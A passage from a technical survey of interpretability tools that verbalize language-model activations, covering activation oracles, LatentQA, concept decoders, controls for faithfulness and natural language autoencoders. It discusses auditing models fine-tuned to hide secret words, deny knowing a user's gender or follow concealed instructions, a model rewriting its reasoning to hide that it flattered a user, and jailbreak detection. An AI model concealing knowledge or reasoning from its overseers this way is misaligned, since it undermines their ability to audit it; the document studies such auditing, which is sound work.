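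A report can depend on the right state and still be false. In another of Lindsey's experiments, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply, where it made no sense, and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 normally called it an accident. When Lindsey also added the "bread" vector to the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its answer depended on its earlier activations, as a grounded report should, but was false because Lindsey had inserted the word.

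Wrong answers are harder to interpret than right ones, especially denials. Gemma 3 27B detected 39% of injections at its best setting, with no false alarms. If half the trials contain an injection, a "yes" makes one almost certain, but after a "no" the probability is still

$$\frac{0.61\times 0.5}{0.61\times 0.5+1\times 0.5}\approx 38\%.$$

In many of those cases, the information is in the model's activations but doesn't reach its answer. Lederman and Mahowald applied the logit lens to replies that denied an injection. In the middle layers, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but the last layers then suppressed "yes". *Latent Introspection* (2026) confined the injection to an earlier turn of the conversation, and the model's most likely answer was "no" with or without an injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective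 Awareness* reports that detection in that experiment rose from 0.3% to 39.9% when the prompt included accurate information about how introspection works.

Some of the suppression comes from training models to deny that they have thoughts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that removing the direction Gemma uses to refuse requests raised detection at strength 2 from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0 to 7.3%. A single vector, trained to improve reporting and added to every run, raised detection on new concepts by 75 percentage points without increasing false alarms.

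Other information may never be available to the model when it answers, for example because it lies outside the J-space that Gurnee and colleagues propose as the set of reportable contents. That may be why Haiku wrongly described its addition as carrying the 1, even though researchers found the two paths in its activations.

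## Training a model to answer questions about activations

Patchscopes and SelfIE rely on a model to describe a kind of input it was never trained on. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) instead fine-tuned the verbalizer on activations paired with questions and answers. The name LatentQA now refers both to the task of answering open-ended questions about activations and to this way of training a model to do it.

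### Where the right answers come from

Nobody can look at an activation and write down the correct answer to a question about it. Pan and colleagues get around this by giving the target model an instruction and then asking the verbalizer about that instruction. Here is one training example, in simplified wording:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction to the target model | Talk like a pirate |
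| User's message | What should I cook tonight? |
| What the verbalizer receives | Layer-15 activations from the user's message only |
| Question to the verbalizer | How will the assistant speak? |
| Correct answer | Like a pirate |

The verbalizer is a copy of the target model, and the activations go in at its lowest layer, ahead of the question. Training adjusts the copy's weights $\phi$ so that the known answer $a$ becomes more probable, given the question $q$ and the activations $h$:

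$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(h,q,a)}\big[-\log p_\phi(a \mid q, h)\big].$$

In some examples the verbalizer receives the activations of the instruction itself, and in others those of the message and the reply. The version in the table is the most demanding. A question about dinner contains nothing about pirates, so the verbalizer has to use whatever attention has carried over from the instruction. If it also received the reply's activations, it could recover the pirate talk and answer from that. (Pan and colleagues also use the trained verbalizer to steer the target model.)

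Another language model wrote the instructions, questions and answers for the 16,732 examples. It based the questions and answers on the instructions without seeing the activations, so the conference version of *LatentQA* calls the data "pseudo-labeled". An answer can therefore be true of the instruction even if the activations don't contain that information.

### Activation oracles, step by step

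According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, it is an open question how well a verbalizer trained this way works on activations and questions unlike those in its training. Karvonen and colleagues tried to improve this by training on more varied data, and they also changed how the activations enter the model.

Suppose a researcher has three activations from layer 18, taken while the target model read a film review. The prompt for the oracle is "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", in which the three question marks after the layer number are placeholders. The oracle, again a fine-tuned copy of the target, runs this prompt through its first two layers. At each placeholder $i$ it now has a vector $h_i$ of its own, and the researcher's code adds the activation $v_i$ to it, rescaled to the same length:

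$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}.$$

If $h_i$ is (3, 4, 0), its length is 5. An activation of (0, 0, 200) then becomes (0, 0, 5), and the sum is (3, 4, 5). An activation of (0, 0, 0.1) gives the same sum. Users therefore don't have to search for a workable scale, as Kharlapenko and colleagues did for SAE features, but the oracle receives no information about the original vector's length.

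Pan and colleagues replaced the placeholder's vector instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this, the oracle's vectors at the placeholder positions grew during training, by a factor of 20 when they inserted activations after the first layer and 100,000 after the second. They preferred the second layer because it gave better results in three tests on Llama-3.3-70B. Adding the activations instead stopped the growth. But replacement can work, since their oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 uses it at the lowest layer with a constant scale.

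The training set has about a million examples from three tasks:

| Task | Examples | What the oracle has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | 600,000 | The tokens just before or just after the ones the activations came from |
| Classification | 336,000 | A yes or no about the text, such as whether a statement is true or a review is positive |
| Questions about instructions | 64,000 | Answers from the data of Pan and colleagues |

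Context prediction makes up most of the set because it can use any text without labels. However, predicting the preceding tokens also directly trains the oracle in text inversion. Karvonen and colleagues tried to limit inversion in the classification task by supplying only a single activation in two thirds of the examples, because the oracle could often recover the text from the whole sequence of activations and classify that instead. They also varied the position of this activation after finding that an oracle trained on one fixed position generalized badly. Training took about 10 hours on one GPU for the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B.

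### What varied data buys

Some of the tests use models fine-tuned to play the game Taboo. Each has learned to hint at a secret word without writing it, and the oracle has to name the word. The oracle trains only on activations from the original model, so its training includes neither the fine-tuned models nor their secrets.

Training on all three tasks gave the best results in ten of twelve combinations of model and test, and in the other two the difference was within the margin of error. Part of this gain could come from having more data, so Karvonen and colleagues compared two oracles trained on 400,000 examples each, one with all three tasks and one without context prediction. The oracle trained on all three did better on most measures, and training on the full million examples improved results further. Training on more varied tasks also made results less sensitive to the learning rate.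 On a test of guessing the user's gender, an oracle trained only on questions about instructions scored 91% at the best learning rate and 65% at the next best, while the scores of an oracle trained on the full mixture were stable across most rates.

However, the gains depend on the model and the task. On the three tests with secrets, the oracle trained only on instructions already matched, within error, the best earlier methods that use a model's internals.

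A capable verbalizer can draw conclusions that the target model never drew, just as it can guess a country from a name. In an example from Anthropic's summary of the work, an oracle combines scattered clues to infer that a user is Irish. According to the same summary, an oracle answers only the questions someone thinks to ask, and one answer can take more computation than producing the activation did.

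### Forcing the answer through a list of concepts

An activation oracle gives no indication of which part of an activation led to its answer. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, make this easier to inspect by splitting the verbalizer in two. An encoder scores each activation $h$ against 32,768 learned directions, keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero. It then turns the result back into a vector:

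$$h' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b\big).$$

The decoder, a lightly fine-tuned copy of the target model, receives these vectors and the question, but never the original activations. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't tailor the list to it. Each direction also gets a description in words, much the way researchers label neurons, and a user can compare these descriptions with the decoder's answer.

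Huang and colleagues train an encoder and a decoder together on web text. The target model, Llama-3.1-8B, reads 32 tokens, and the decoder predicts the next 16 from the concepts active in the second half of those 32. They then freeze the encoder and fine-tune the decoder on questions about what the target assumes about a user, such as marital status. On gender and age, which were held out of the fine-tuning, the decoder did about as well as a LatentQA verbalizer that received the full activations, if the joint training was long enough.

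The bottleneck hurts the decoder's performance more on harder questions. When a jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model into a harmful answer) hid the request inside a dream, the decoder identified the harmful action in 50% of cases, while every other method stayed below 30%. On a more convoluted jailbreak, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the decoder's success rate, even though it had never trained on unfiltered activations.

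The list can also be hard to interpret. In one example where the model took the user to be male, the relevant concepts were the names "Jeff" and "Luis". In another test, the researchers asked whether Llama was more concerned about the user or itself when it refused harmful requests. Llama usually cites the user's safety, but about half the decoder's answers mentioned legal liability. A concept about legal contexts was active in 48 of the 50 cases, which Huang and colleagues take as independent support for those answers. The support seems weak because the concept's description also covers full stops and references to future events.

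Their arithmetic example is better because an intervention supports the explanation. Llama often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. The decoder's output mentioned dates or times in about 30% of these cases, and date concepts were active in over 90%. Meng and colleagues had already found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects the mistake.

### Vague answers and confident inventions

In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) took the oracles Karvonen and colleagues had released for Qwen3 models and tried them on new problems. About half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. When the researchers pushed for specifics, the oracles gave confident but fabricated answers.

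Three of the tasks were designed so that recovering the nearby text wouldn't help, and the oracles scored at or near chance on all three. In one, the target model had read an arithmetic problem but had not begun to answer, and the oracle had to predict the answer. The oracle gave the same few numbers whatever the problem was. In another, the target model had changed its answer to suit the user's preference, then written reasoning that justified the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle couldn't reliably distinguish this from ordinary reasoning.

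*Building Better Activation Oracles* attributes the poor result on user preferences largely to the scoring method. Oracles built on Qwen tend to answer "no" to everything, so their accuracy on such a task was 0.50. But the probability they gave to "yes" was still generally higher when "yes" was correct. Given a random case where the answer was "yes" and another where it was "no", the original oracle gave "yes" a higher probability in the first case 83% of the time. This explanation doesn't apply to the arithmetic task, where "no" isn't a possible answer.

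The oracles did better on tasks close to their training, such as predicting neighbouring tokens or choosing among plausible reasons why a model was about to revise its reasoning. They also detected slight steering of the target model before its text visibly changed.

Results can also depend on the wording of the question. In their jailbreak tests, Huang and colleagues tried three phrasings and reported the most successful one for each method and jailbreak. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two prompts for each test of secrets and chose between them using separate validation prompts. Someone investigating an unfamiliar model has no known answers to guide that choice and should expect somewhat worse results than the published ones.

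### A better recipe, and AObench

*Building Better Activation Oracles* attributes much of the vagueness to the questions about instructions. Many of them are about details of a complicated prompt that may be hard to recover from the activations or absent from them, so training on these questions rewards guessing.

The replacement data start from the target model's own chains of thought, its written-out reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cuts each chain in two and writes a question about the second part. The question must be difficult to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the activations there. For instance, the oracle might have to explain a change of approach that the target model does not state until the second part.

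The researchers also ran context prediction on text the target model had written, supplied activations from five neighbouring layers at once and doubled the injection strength. To measure the effect, they built AObench, a set of eleven evaluations that includes Taboo, the task on user preferences and tests for vague or invented answers. One evaluation uses activations from identical tokens preceded by different text, and checks whether the oracle's answers differ as they should.

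The full recipe raised the average score from 0.244 to 0.435, with scores adjusted so that guessing gives 0. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310, and switching context prediction to the model's own text raised it only to 0.274. The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, a large relative gain, but many answers were still vague. The oracle at first invented things more often, because the new data taught it to give details. The other changes more than offset this, and the stronger injection alone raised the score for avoiding inventions from 79% to 85%.

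The researchers call the gains in capability marginal and those in ease of use substantial. Several other ideas didn't help. Extra training on narrow tasks let the oracle match linear probes but never clearly outperform them. Reinforcement learning improved some scores and worsened others, and the researchers found it hard to get a judge model to distinguish good answers from bad ones. They expect natural language autoencoders to be a better starting point for oracles than context prediction.

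### A blind spot where one would expect expertise

*Building Better Activation Oracles* lists training oracles directly on activations from fine-tuned models as a future direction. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that this can make an oracle worse at interpreting the model under investigation, even though training on that model might be expected to help.

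They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B for Taboo with five secret words: leaf, moon, wave, flag and book. They then trained an oracle on each copy's activations, using the questions and tasks of Karvonen and colleagues. For the copies that gave hints and had trained only on the game, the results were:

| Oracle trained on activations from | Names the secret word |
|---|---|
| The original model | 94% |
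| A copy with a different secret word | 71% |
| A copy with the same secret word | 35% |

Training the oracle on any Taboo model did some harm, and training on the same word did much more. When one model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained around either word gave that word a low probability and the other a much higher one. The failure therefore comes from the oracle and is specific to the word it was trained around.

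The oracle does seem to encode the hidden word. A linear probe on the oracle's late-layer activations could tell which of the five words the target was hiding far more often than chance, even though the logit lens often ranked the word poorly. Bersia and Gaintseva also removed the oracle's fine-tuning from a few layers at a time. Removing it from layers 18 to 23 restored the word's probability most, which suggests that training had changed how those layers pass the concept to the output.

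The study doesn't identify the exact computation. A plausible reason for the effect is that the secret word left a trace in nearly every training activation, whatever the question was. A signal that is always present doesn't help the oracle choose between answers, so training could teach the oracle to ignore it. The effect was smaller when the copies had learned to refuse questions about their secret, partly because all the oracles struggled with those copies. The study also covers only one base model. It still gives auditors a reason to train the oracle on the original model, as Karvonen and colleagues did, because a hidden goal that affects everything a model does would also be a constant signal.

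### Choosing activations and questions

Giving the oracle more activations usually helps, but it also makes text inversion easier. Karvonen and colleagues found that supplying the whole sequence beat a single position in all their comparisons except Taboo. On Taboo, using only the activation at the start of the assistant's turn worked better, and raised accuracy from 4.4% to 21.6% for an oracle trained only on questions about instructions. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that fabrications became steadily rarer as the number of positions grew. When the oracle had to explain why a model was about to change course, its average score out of 5 rose from 1.26 with the last activation to 2.10 with the last fifty.

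The best layer to read activations from varies between models. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested four oracles on Taboo. Qwen3.6-27B's oracle named the secret word 41% of the time from activations three quarters of the way up the model, but only 6% of the time from activations halfway up. For Gemma-2-9B, activations from a quarter of the way up worked best.

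If one can list the possible answers, it is better to have the oracle score them than to let it write freely. Torrielli and colleagues compute the probability of each candidate word $w$ and divide by the total for all twenty candidates:

$$c(w)=\frac{P(w\mid q,h)}{\sum_{w'}P(w'\mid q,h)}.$$

Almost all the wrong free-text answers named none of the candidates. They were either blank or words such as "secret" or "password". Suppose the oracle gives "secret" 50%, "moon" 12% and "leaf" 3%. In free text it will probably write "secret", but if the choice is limited to the candidates "moon" and "leaf", "moon" gets 80%. When the free-text answer was wrong, scoring the candidates found the right word in a third to a half of cases.

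The method picks a candidate from the list even if none is correct. It is therefore suitable for testing a hypothesis, but not for finding a goal nobody has thought of.

### How much confidence to place in an answer

Karvonen and colleagues note that their oracles often answer even when they have little evidence. Asking an oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 doesn't help. In tests by Torrielli and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B's oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and Qwen3.6-27B's gave higher numbers on average when it was wrong than when it was right.

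When there is no list of candidate answers, one can randomly sample twenty answers to the same question, take the most common one, and use its share of the twenty as the confidence. The table compares this method with scoring the candidates. "Separation" is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

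| Oracle | Correct: agreement | Correct: scored list | Separation: written number | Separation: agreement | Separation: scored list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40% | 65% | 52% | 83% | 94% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 40% | 85% | 94% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 50% | 72% | 92% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 53% | 89% | 96% |

A confidence is calibrated if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. At the default sampling temperature, agreement among the twenty samples differed from accuracy by about 6 percentage points on average for Qwen3-8B and 13 to 18 for the other models. Using five known secret words to choose the temperature brought the error close to the lowest achieved at any temperature. With more known answers, rescaling the probability of a single answer can give a similarly good confidence without the other nineteen samples.

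An auditor looking for something unknown has no candidate answers and no known correct ones, but agreement among an oracle's samples can still show which answers to check first. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, an oracle answered 46.6% of Taboo questions correctly. When the researchers kept only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3% were correct, but this discarded four fifths of the questions.

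These figures come from a game with one-word answers. Agreement measures how consistently an oracle answers, so it is less useful for catching errors the oracle makes repeatedly. An oracle that produces the same few numbers for every arithmetic problem could be wrong even when most of its samples agree.

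## Checking whether an answer comes from the activation

A verbalizer's answer can be confident, consistent and correct even if the verbalizer only recovered the input text from the activation, or guessed from the question. Researchers can test for this by giving the verbalizer less or different information and seeing whether its answers change. Li and colleagues did this for Patchscopes and for verbalizers trained on Pan and colleagues' LatentQA data.

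### Answering from the text alone

The cheapest control is to leave out the activation and give the verbalizer the text that the target model read. Li and colleagues tried this on a set of factual questions that earlier papers had used to test both methods. One input ends "The iPhone 4s can also run iOS", and the verbalizer has to name the company that developed the product. There are six kinds of question, with topics from currencies to constellations. The table gives the average accuracy:

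| Model | LatentQA training | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral-8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

So the activations gave no overall advantage. A high score on these questions shows only that the activations retain enough of the input to answer them, not that the verbalizer reads anything the target has computed from it.

Results on some tasks differ from the averages. On Llama, the LatentQA verbalizer did significantly better at naming an athlete's sport (84% against 76%) and position (66% against 59%), and significantly worse at naming the country a food comes from (45% against 58%). The scoring may account for part of the gap on the sports questions, because it accepts an answer only within the first 20 tokens, which penalizes an untrained chat model's longer replies.

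The Patchscopes figure also depends on how the code is run. When Li and colleagues ran their released code one example at a time instead of in parallel on several GPUs, the average rose from 38% to 49%. This is still well below the text-only score, but the 11-point rise is larger than many effects that papers in this field report.

A fair baseline should get all the text the target model has read, because attention can carry information from any earlier token into an activation. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a forum account of the study by Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, describes a test in which an oracle had to explain why Qwen3-32B was about to change course in its reasoning. A language model that saw only the few tokens the activations came from answered none of 181 questions correctly, but it got 51 right when it also saw the user's problem. About 10% of the oracle's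 answers were correct and specific. After the researchers discarded those that a language model could work out from the preceding text, about half remained, or roughly 100 of the 2,300 answers in total. These remaining answers are some evidence that the oracle read more than nearby words.

### Asking without an activation

A verbalizer may also have learned the answer in training. One can test for this by asking the same question without inserting an activation. The same researchers used an oracle to try to reveal what Qwen3 models withhold about subjects censored in China, such as the 1989 events in Tiananmen Square. The oracle distinguished sensitive subjects from banal ones every time, but it was a fine-tuned copy of Qwen and had learned the same facts. Ordinary Qwen did about as well on most prompts when given the transcript, and the oracle disclosed censored information more readily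 without activations than with them. The researchers think that oracle training had partly undone the model's censorship. The oracle's disclosures are therefore not evidence of what the target's activations represented.

### Rebuilding the text from the activation

The text-only control shows that the text is enough to answer the questions, but not that the activation contains the text. Li and colleagues tested this by training an inverter, a model that takes activations from layer 15 and reproduces the input. They trained it on 8.8 million passages from a search dataset and none of the test questions. An ordinary Llama chat model then answered the questions from the rebuilt text, without receiving the activations.

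Given activations from every token position, the inverter recovered the input almost word for word (95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with the original wording). Answers based on its reconstructions were right 64% of the time on average, compared with 61% for the LatentQA verbalizer at the same layer.

The best inverter scored only 13 on BLEU when reconstructing text from a single activation. For example, it rebuilt "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" as "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". Answers based on these inaccurate reconstructions were still right about 30% of the time. Patchscopes was right about 10% of the time with one activation inserted at one layer, and 38% when success at any layer counted.

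Li and colleagues write that inversion always won when both methods were limited to one layer, but in their own results the LatentQA verbalizer stayed ahead on athletes' positions (68% against 58%) and sports (83% against 76%). Longer replies don't seem to be the whole reason, because when the researchers gave the same LatentQA training to the model that answered from the rebuilt text, it did worse on both tasks. The target's layers may have already retrieved something about the athletes, which would save the verbalizer a step. If so, the result would be slight evidence that the verbalizer does the kind of reading these tools are supposed to do.

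The experiment shows that text inversion is enough to explain most of these scores. It doesn't show that verbalizers actually use text inversion, since they could reach the same answers in another way.

More recent work has made inversion more competitive. Zhao and colleagues trained a small inverter, with 0.6 billion parameters, on activations from a Mistral model forty times its size. The inverter produces its text without access to the questions. After several rounds of preference training, it scored 0.520 on questions about the activations, compared with 0.516 for a LatentQA verbalizer and 0.496 for an activation oracle, both built on the Mistral model. Differences this small don't show that inversion is better. But if a tool that only reconstructs the input can match tools trained to answer questions, answering these questions probably doesn't require much information beyond the input.

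### Planting facts that only the target has learned

To rule out answers based on the text, a test needs facts that the text doesn't contain and the verbalizer hasn't learned. PersonaQA, Li and colleagues' dataset of invented people, is designed to provide such facts. It gives each of 72 people a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Other language models wrote 500 biographies and interviews about each person, and the researchers fine-tuned the target model, but not the verbalizer, on these texts. The target then read "My name is" followed by a name, and the verbalizer had to give the six attributes.

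The table gives Llama's average accuracy over the six attributes for the original version, the shuffled one and the invented one, in which even the names are made up:

| Version | Example | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Mohammad Aziz, Pakistan, cricket | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz, France, skiing | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Invented | Gravos Brixuna, Veloria, Zephyrball | 0% | 0% | 0% |

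The original version mostly measures how well a verbalizer guesses from names. The LatentQA verbalizer got 72% of the countries right in that version and 3% in the shuffled one. Patchscopes still gets some shuffled facts right, but it has 32 attempts at each question, one per layer. When Li and colleagues gave an ordinary Llama model the same number of attempts and no activations, it averaged 8%.

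They also graded the answers about the shuffled target against the original attributes. The LatentQA verbalizer gave the original country 94% of the time.

Li and colleagues conclude that the verbalizer relied on its own knowledge. That is the most likely explanation, but the shuffled version can't prove it. Before the fine-tuning, the target, which is also a Llama model, had already learned that people called Mohammad Aziz often come from Pakistan. Its activation at the end of the name might therefore represent "Pakistan", which would make "Pakistan" a faithful answer.

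The invented version removes this ambiguity because no model has prior associations with Gravos Brixuna. The target had learned the facts fairly well. It correctly completed 50% to 92% of sentences such as "Gravos Brixuna is from", depending on the attribute, but neither verbalization method recovered any of the facts.

But the invented version also makes the verbalizer's task harder for a reason that has little to do with faithfulness. To be marked correct, the verbalizer has to write "Veloria", a word that wasn't in its training data. Even if the activation represented the country clearly, the verbalizer might be unable to name it.

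### When the verbalizer knows more than the target

Li and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, training a verbalizer on invented facts and giving it activations from an ordinary Llama model that had never learned them. A verbalizer that reported only what the Llama model represented would score zero. On average, the LatentQA verbalizer gave the "right" invented attribute 27% of the time, and Patchscopes 37%.

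This test used a larger set of 200 invented people, with at most ten possible answers per attribute. Guessing would score at least 10%, and more if some answers were more common than others. So we can't tell from the scores how much the verbalizer remembered about each person and how much it guessed from a list of familiar answers. Either way, it presented facts as a description of activations that couldn't have contained them.

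When both models had trained on the invented world, the LatentQA verbalizer scored 24% and Patchscopes 35%, up from zero. These scores don't show that the verbalizer read people's attributes from the target, because they were no higher than in the reverse test, where there was nothing to read. The verbalizer couldn't simply recall the attributes, since its training left out the people in the test, but the improvement may just come from learning the possible answers.

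### Was the fact there to be read?

A low score counts against a verbalizer only if the activation contained the answer. Li and colleagues checked this with a linear probe on the larger set. They trained it on layer-15 activations from the last token of 160 names and tested it on the other 40. The probe averaged 25%, about the same as the LatentQA verbalizer.

On this evidence, the activations contained little information about these people that a linear probe could extract, perhaps because the model didn't need to retrieve it. The probe may also have missed some, since 160 examples are few for vectors with 4,096 numbers. The target could supply only 20% of the countries in the larger set, so neither tool could have extracted many of them from its activations.

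The zero scores are therefore weak evidence that verbalizers can't read what a target has learned. Li and colleagues didn't run a probe on the 72-person version where those scores occurred, and the facts may have been just as faint there. A failure is clearly due to the verbalizer only when a probe succeeds where the verbalizer fails, as when Bersia and Gaintseva decoded a secret word from inside an oracle that didn't name it.

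Another of Li and colleagues' tests avoids part of this problem by making the target retrieve a name. The target read a description of a person from the shuffled set that gave all six attributes and ended with "Their name is". A Patchscope then had to supply the name. When the verbalizer had learned the same facts as the target, it gave the full name in 15% to 19% of cases, depending on the layer. When it had learned the original facts instead, it never gave the full name, but it gave part of it in up to 14% of cases from the last layers, where the target was about to output the first name. That part came from the target, but Li and colleagues point out that the logit lens could have found it too.

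Two findings hold whether or not the planted facts were in the activations. First, when the answer to a question is in the text, a verbalizer's correct answer doesn't show that it reads the target's computation. Second, the reverse test shows directly that a verbalizer will readily report things the target doesn't represent. The experiments used two methods on models with 8 billion parameters, and they leave open whether verbalizers can ever read what only the target has learned.

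### Biographical facts that oracles recovered

Karvonen and colleagues give a partly positive answer. They built their own shuffled PersonaQA, with 100 people, and taught it to Claude Haiku 3.5 and three open models. They left out the invented version because they wanted answers to be words a verbalizer already knows. They had trained their oracles only on activations from the original models. An oracle was given activations from "My name is Maria Silva" and had to answer questions such as what her favourite food was.

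On the open models, an untrained verbalizer was right about 5% of the time and the full oracle about 14%, although the models themselves could answer more than 80% of such questions. On Haiku, the oracle was right 35% of the time.

The small gain on the open models may come from guessing common answers. Shuffling breaks the link between names and attributes but doesn't change how common each answer is. An oracle that always answered "football" would be right about everyone whose favourite sport is football, and oracle training might teach a model to give short, common answers. One could check this by asking the same oracle about the same names with activations from the target before it learned the facts. Any remaining accuracy would have to come from guessing.

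Results on yes-or-no questions are harder to explain this way, because half the right answers were "yes" and half "no". The oracles clearly beat untrained verbalizers on all four models. With Llama and Qwen, they also beat the target, which scored only about 55% when asked, for example, whether Maria Silva's favourite sport was hockey. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain information the target can't use to answer questions in that form. They also warn that the target's poor performance may mean the facts aren't represented robustly, which would limit any tool that reads them.

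### Secret words, and the same text with different targets

Secret words should be easier to read from activations than biographical facts, because a model that is hinting at a word has to represent it in some way. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), by Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, introduced the Taboo models and two other kinds of models trained to keep a secret. In the Taboo test, a model based on Gemma-2-9B is given the prompt "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?" and declines to answer. This text contains no clue to the secret word, so recovering the text from the activation doesn't help find the word.

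Karvonen and colleagues' oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. Oracles for other models have done better. Bersia and Gaintseva report 94% for Qwen3-8B, but on only five words. The second group of models had learned the user's gender in training but denied knowing it. The oracle identified the gender 97% of the time, though guessing between the two possible answers would be right 50% of the time.

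The third kind of secret was an instruction that Llama-3.3-70B followed without revealing. The oracle recovered it in 59% of cases, against 52% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. This is a weaker test of reading the activation, because the prompt contained the instruction in base64, a standard way of writing text as letters and digits. A verbalizer that recovered the string could in principle decode it itself.

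These secrets aren't strictly privileged information, because prompting can reveal them too. The most effective method without access to internals was to make the secret-keeping model write the user's next message. Cywiński and colleagues tried several openings for this message on separate examples and kept the one that worked best. One opening they tried with the Taboo models was "Alright, I'm ready to guess. It's:", which left the model to fill in the secret word. The oracle matched or beat this method on the secret word and the gender, but did worse on the hidden instruction.

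An even cleaner control is to keep the text and the verbalizer the same and change only the target model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) does this with three Taboo models built on the same base model, each with its own secret word. The three models read identical prompts, and a verbalizer trained on the base model, with no further adaptation, gave a different answer for each. The text and the verbalizer's own knowledge were the same each time, so the difference must have come from the activations.

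The Taboo result is the strongest evidence that verbalizers can read something a target has learned and the text doesn't contain. But the target's fine-tuning concentrated on the word being read, and such training can leave traces that are unusually easy to read. Karvonen and colleagues point out that, to reduce this risk, 90% of the Taboo models' training data was ordinary chat. Something that an ordinary model represents only briefly may still be much harder to read.

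Oracles did badly when the difference came from the conversation instead of from fine-tuning. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, the target solved 25 problems in two versions, one complete and one with necessary information missing. The researchers picked 54 short passages that could occur in either solution, such as "That means we only need to", and compared the oracle's answers about each passage in the two versions. The oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of the 54 cases and never identified what was missing. When nothing was missing, it still claimed 59% of the time that something was. As with the planted facts, the activations at those words may not have contained the difference, and only a separate test, such as a probe, could show whether they did.

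The researchers also changed an earlier step in the target's reasoning without changing the words whose activations they read. In one case, the target switched from checking 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity to checking its last digit, and the oracle's explanation changed to match. But "units digit" appeared just before the words whose activations were read. In the 15 edited examples, every correct update repeated such a keyword, so text inversion could still explain these updates.

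### A checklist

The first three controls are easy enough to run on almost any question. The others require a model trained for the purpose, or enough known answers to fit a probe.

| Control | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Give a copy of the model all the text the target read, and no activation | The answer follows from the text and general knowledge |
| Ask the verbalizer the same question with no activation | The verbalizer already knew the answer or guessed it from the question |
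| Give the baseline as many attempts as the verbalizer | The verbalizer succeeded by having more chances |
| Rebuild the text from the activation and answer from that | Recovering the text would be enough to get the same score |
| Plant shuffled facts in the target, using familiar words | The verbalizer guessed from stereotypes |
| Use activations from the target before it learned the facts | The score comes from popular answers or the verbalizer's own knowledge |
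| Use the same text and verbalizer with targets that have different secrets | The answer comes from the text or the verbalizer alone |
| When the verbalizer fails, try a linear probe on the same activations | If the probe succeeds, the information was absent |

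## Training explanations from which the activation can be rebuilt

LatentQA and activation oracles learn from questions with known answers, so researchers can only train them on what they already know, or assume, about an activation. The natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, avoids this limit. It consists of a verbalizer, which writes a text from one activation, and a reconstructor, which tries to rebuild the activation from that text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, explains that nobody can check directly whether an explanation is accurate, so during training it counts as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. The target model produces the right answer, the activation itself, for any text it reads, so nobody has to label anything except in a start-up stage.

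Chalnev independently built a verbalizer and a reconstructor and trained them in a similar way, under the name cycle-consistent activation oracles. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had proposed a related design, the consistency lens, in 2023.

### From vector to text and back

The verbalizer is a full copy of the target model, prompted to describe a vector in four or five short snippets. The activation, multiplied by a constant, replaces the input vector of a placeholder token in the prompt. The length of the inserted vector matters, as it did for the SAE directions that Kharlapenko and colleagues inserted. For open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest a length around the 75th percentile for activations at that layer, which is much longer than an ordinary token's input vector. They suspect that a vector this large passes through the early layers almost unchanged until it reaches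 layers that can use it.

The reconstructor is a copy of the target that stops at the layer the activation came from. It reads a short prompt that presents the explanation as a text to be summarized. A learned matrix and offset then turn its activation at the last token into the reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld explain that this last step is necessary because the model's state after reading a description of a text lies in a different region from its state after reading the text itself. The matrix and offset map the first region to the second.

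Training tries to make the reconstruction error as small as possible. If $V$ is the verbalizer, $R$ the reconstructor, $h$ an activation scaled to length 1 and $z$ an explanation, the error is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim V(h)}\big[\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2\big].$$

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) compares this with the error of a system that ignores the explanation and always returns the average activation $\bar h$:

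$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\big[\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2\big]}.$$

Take a toy data set of two activations with two numbers each:

| Activation | Rebuilt from the explanation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.08 |
| (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.40 |

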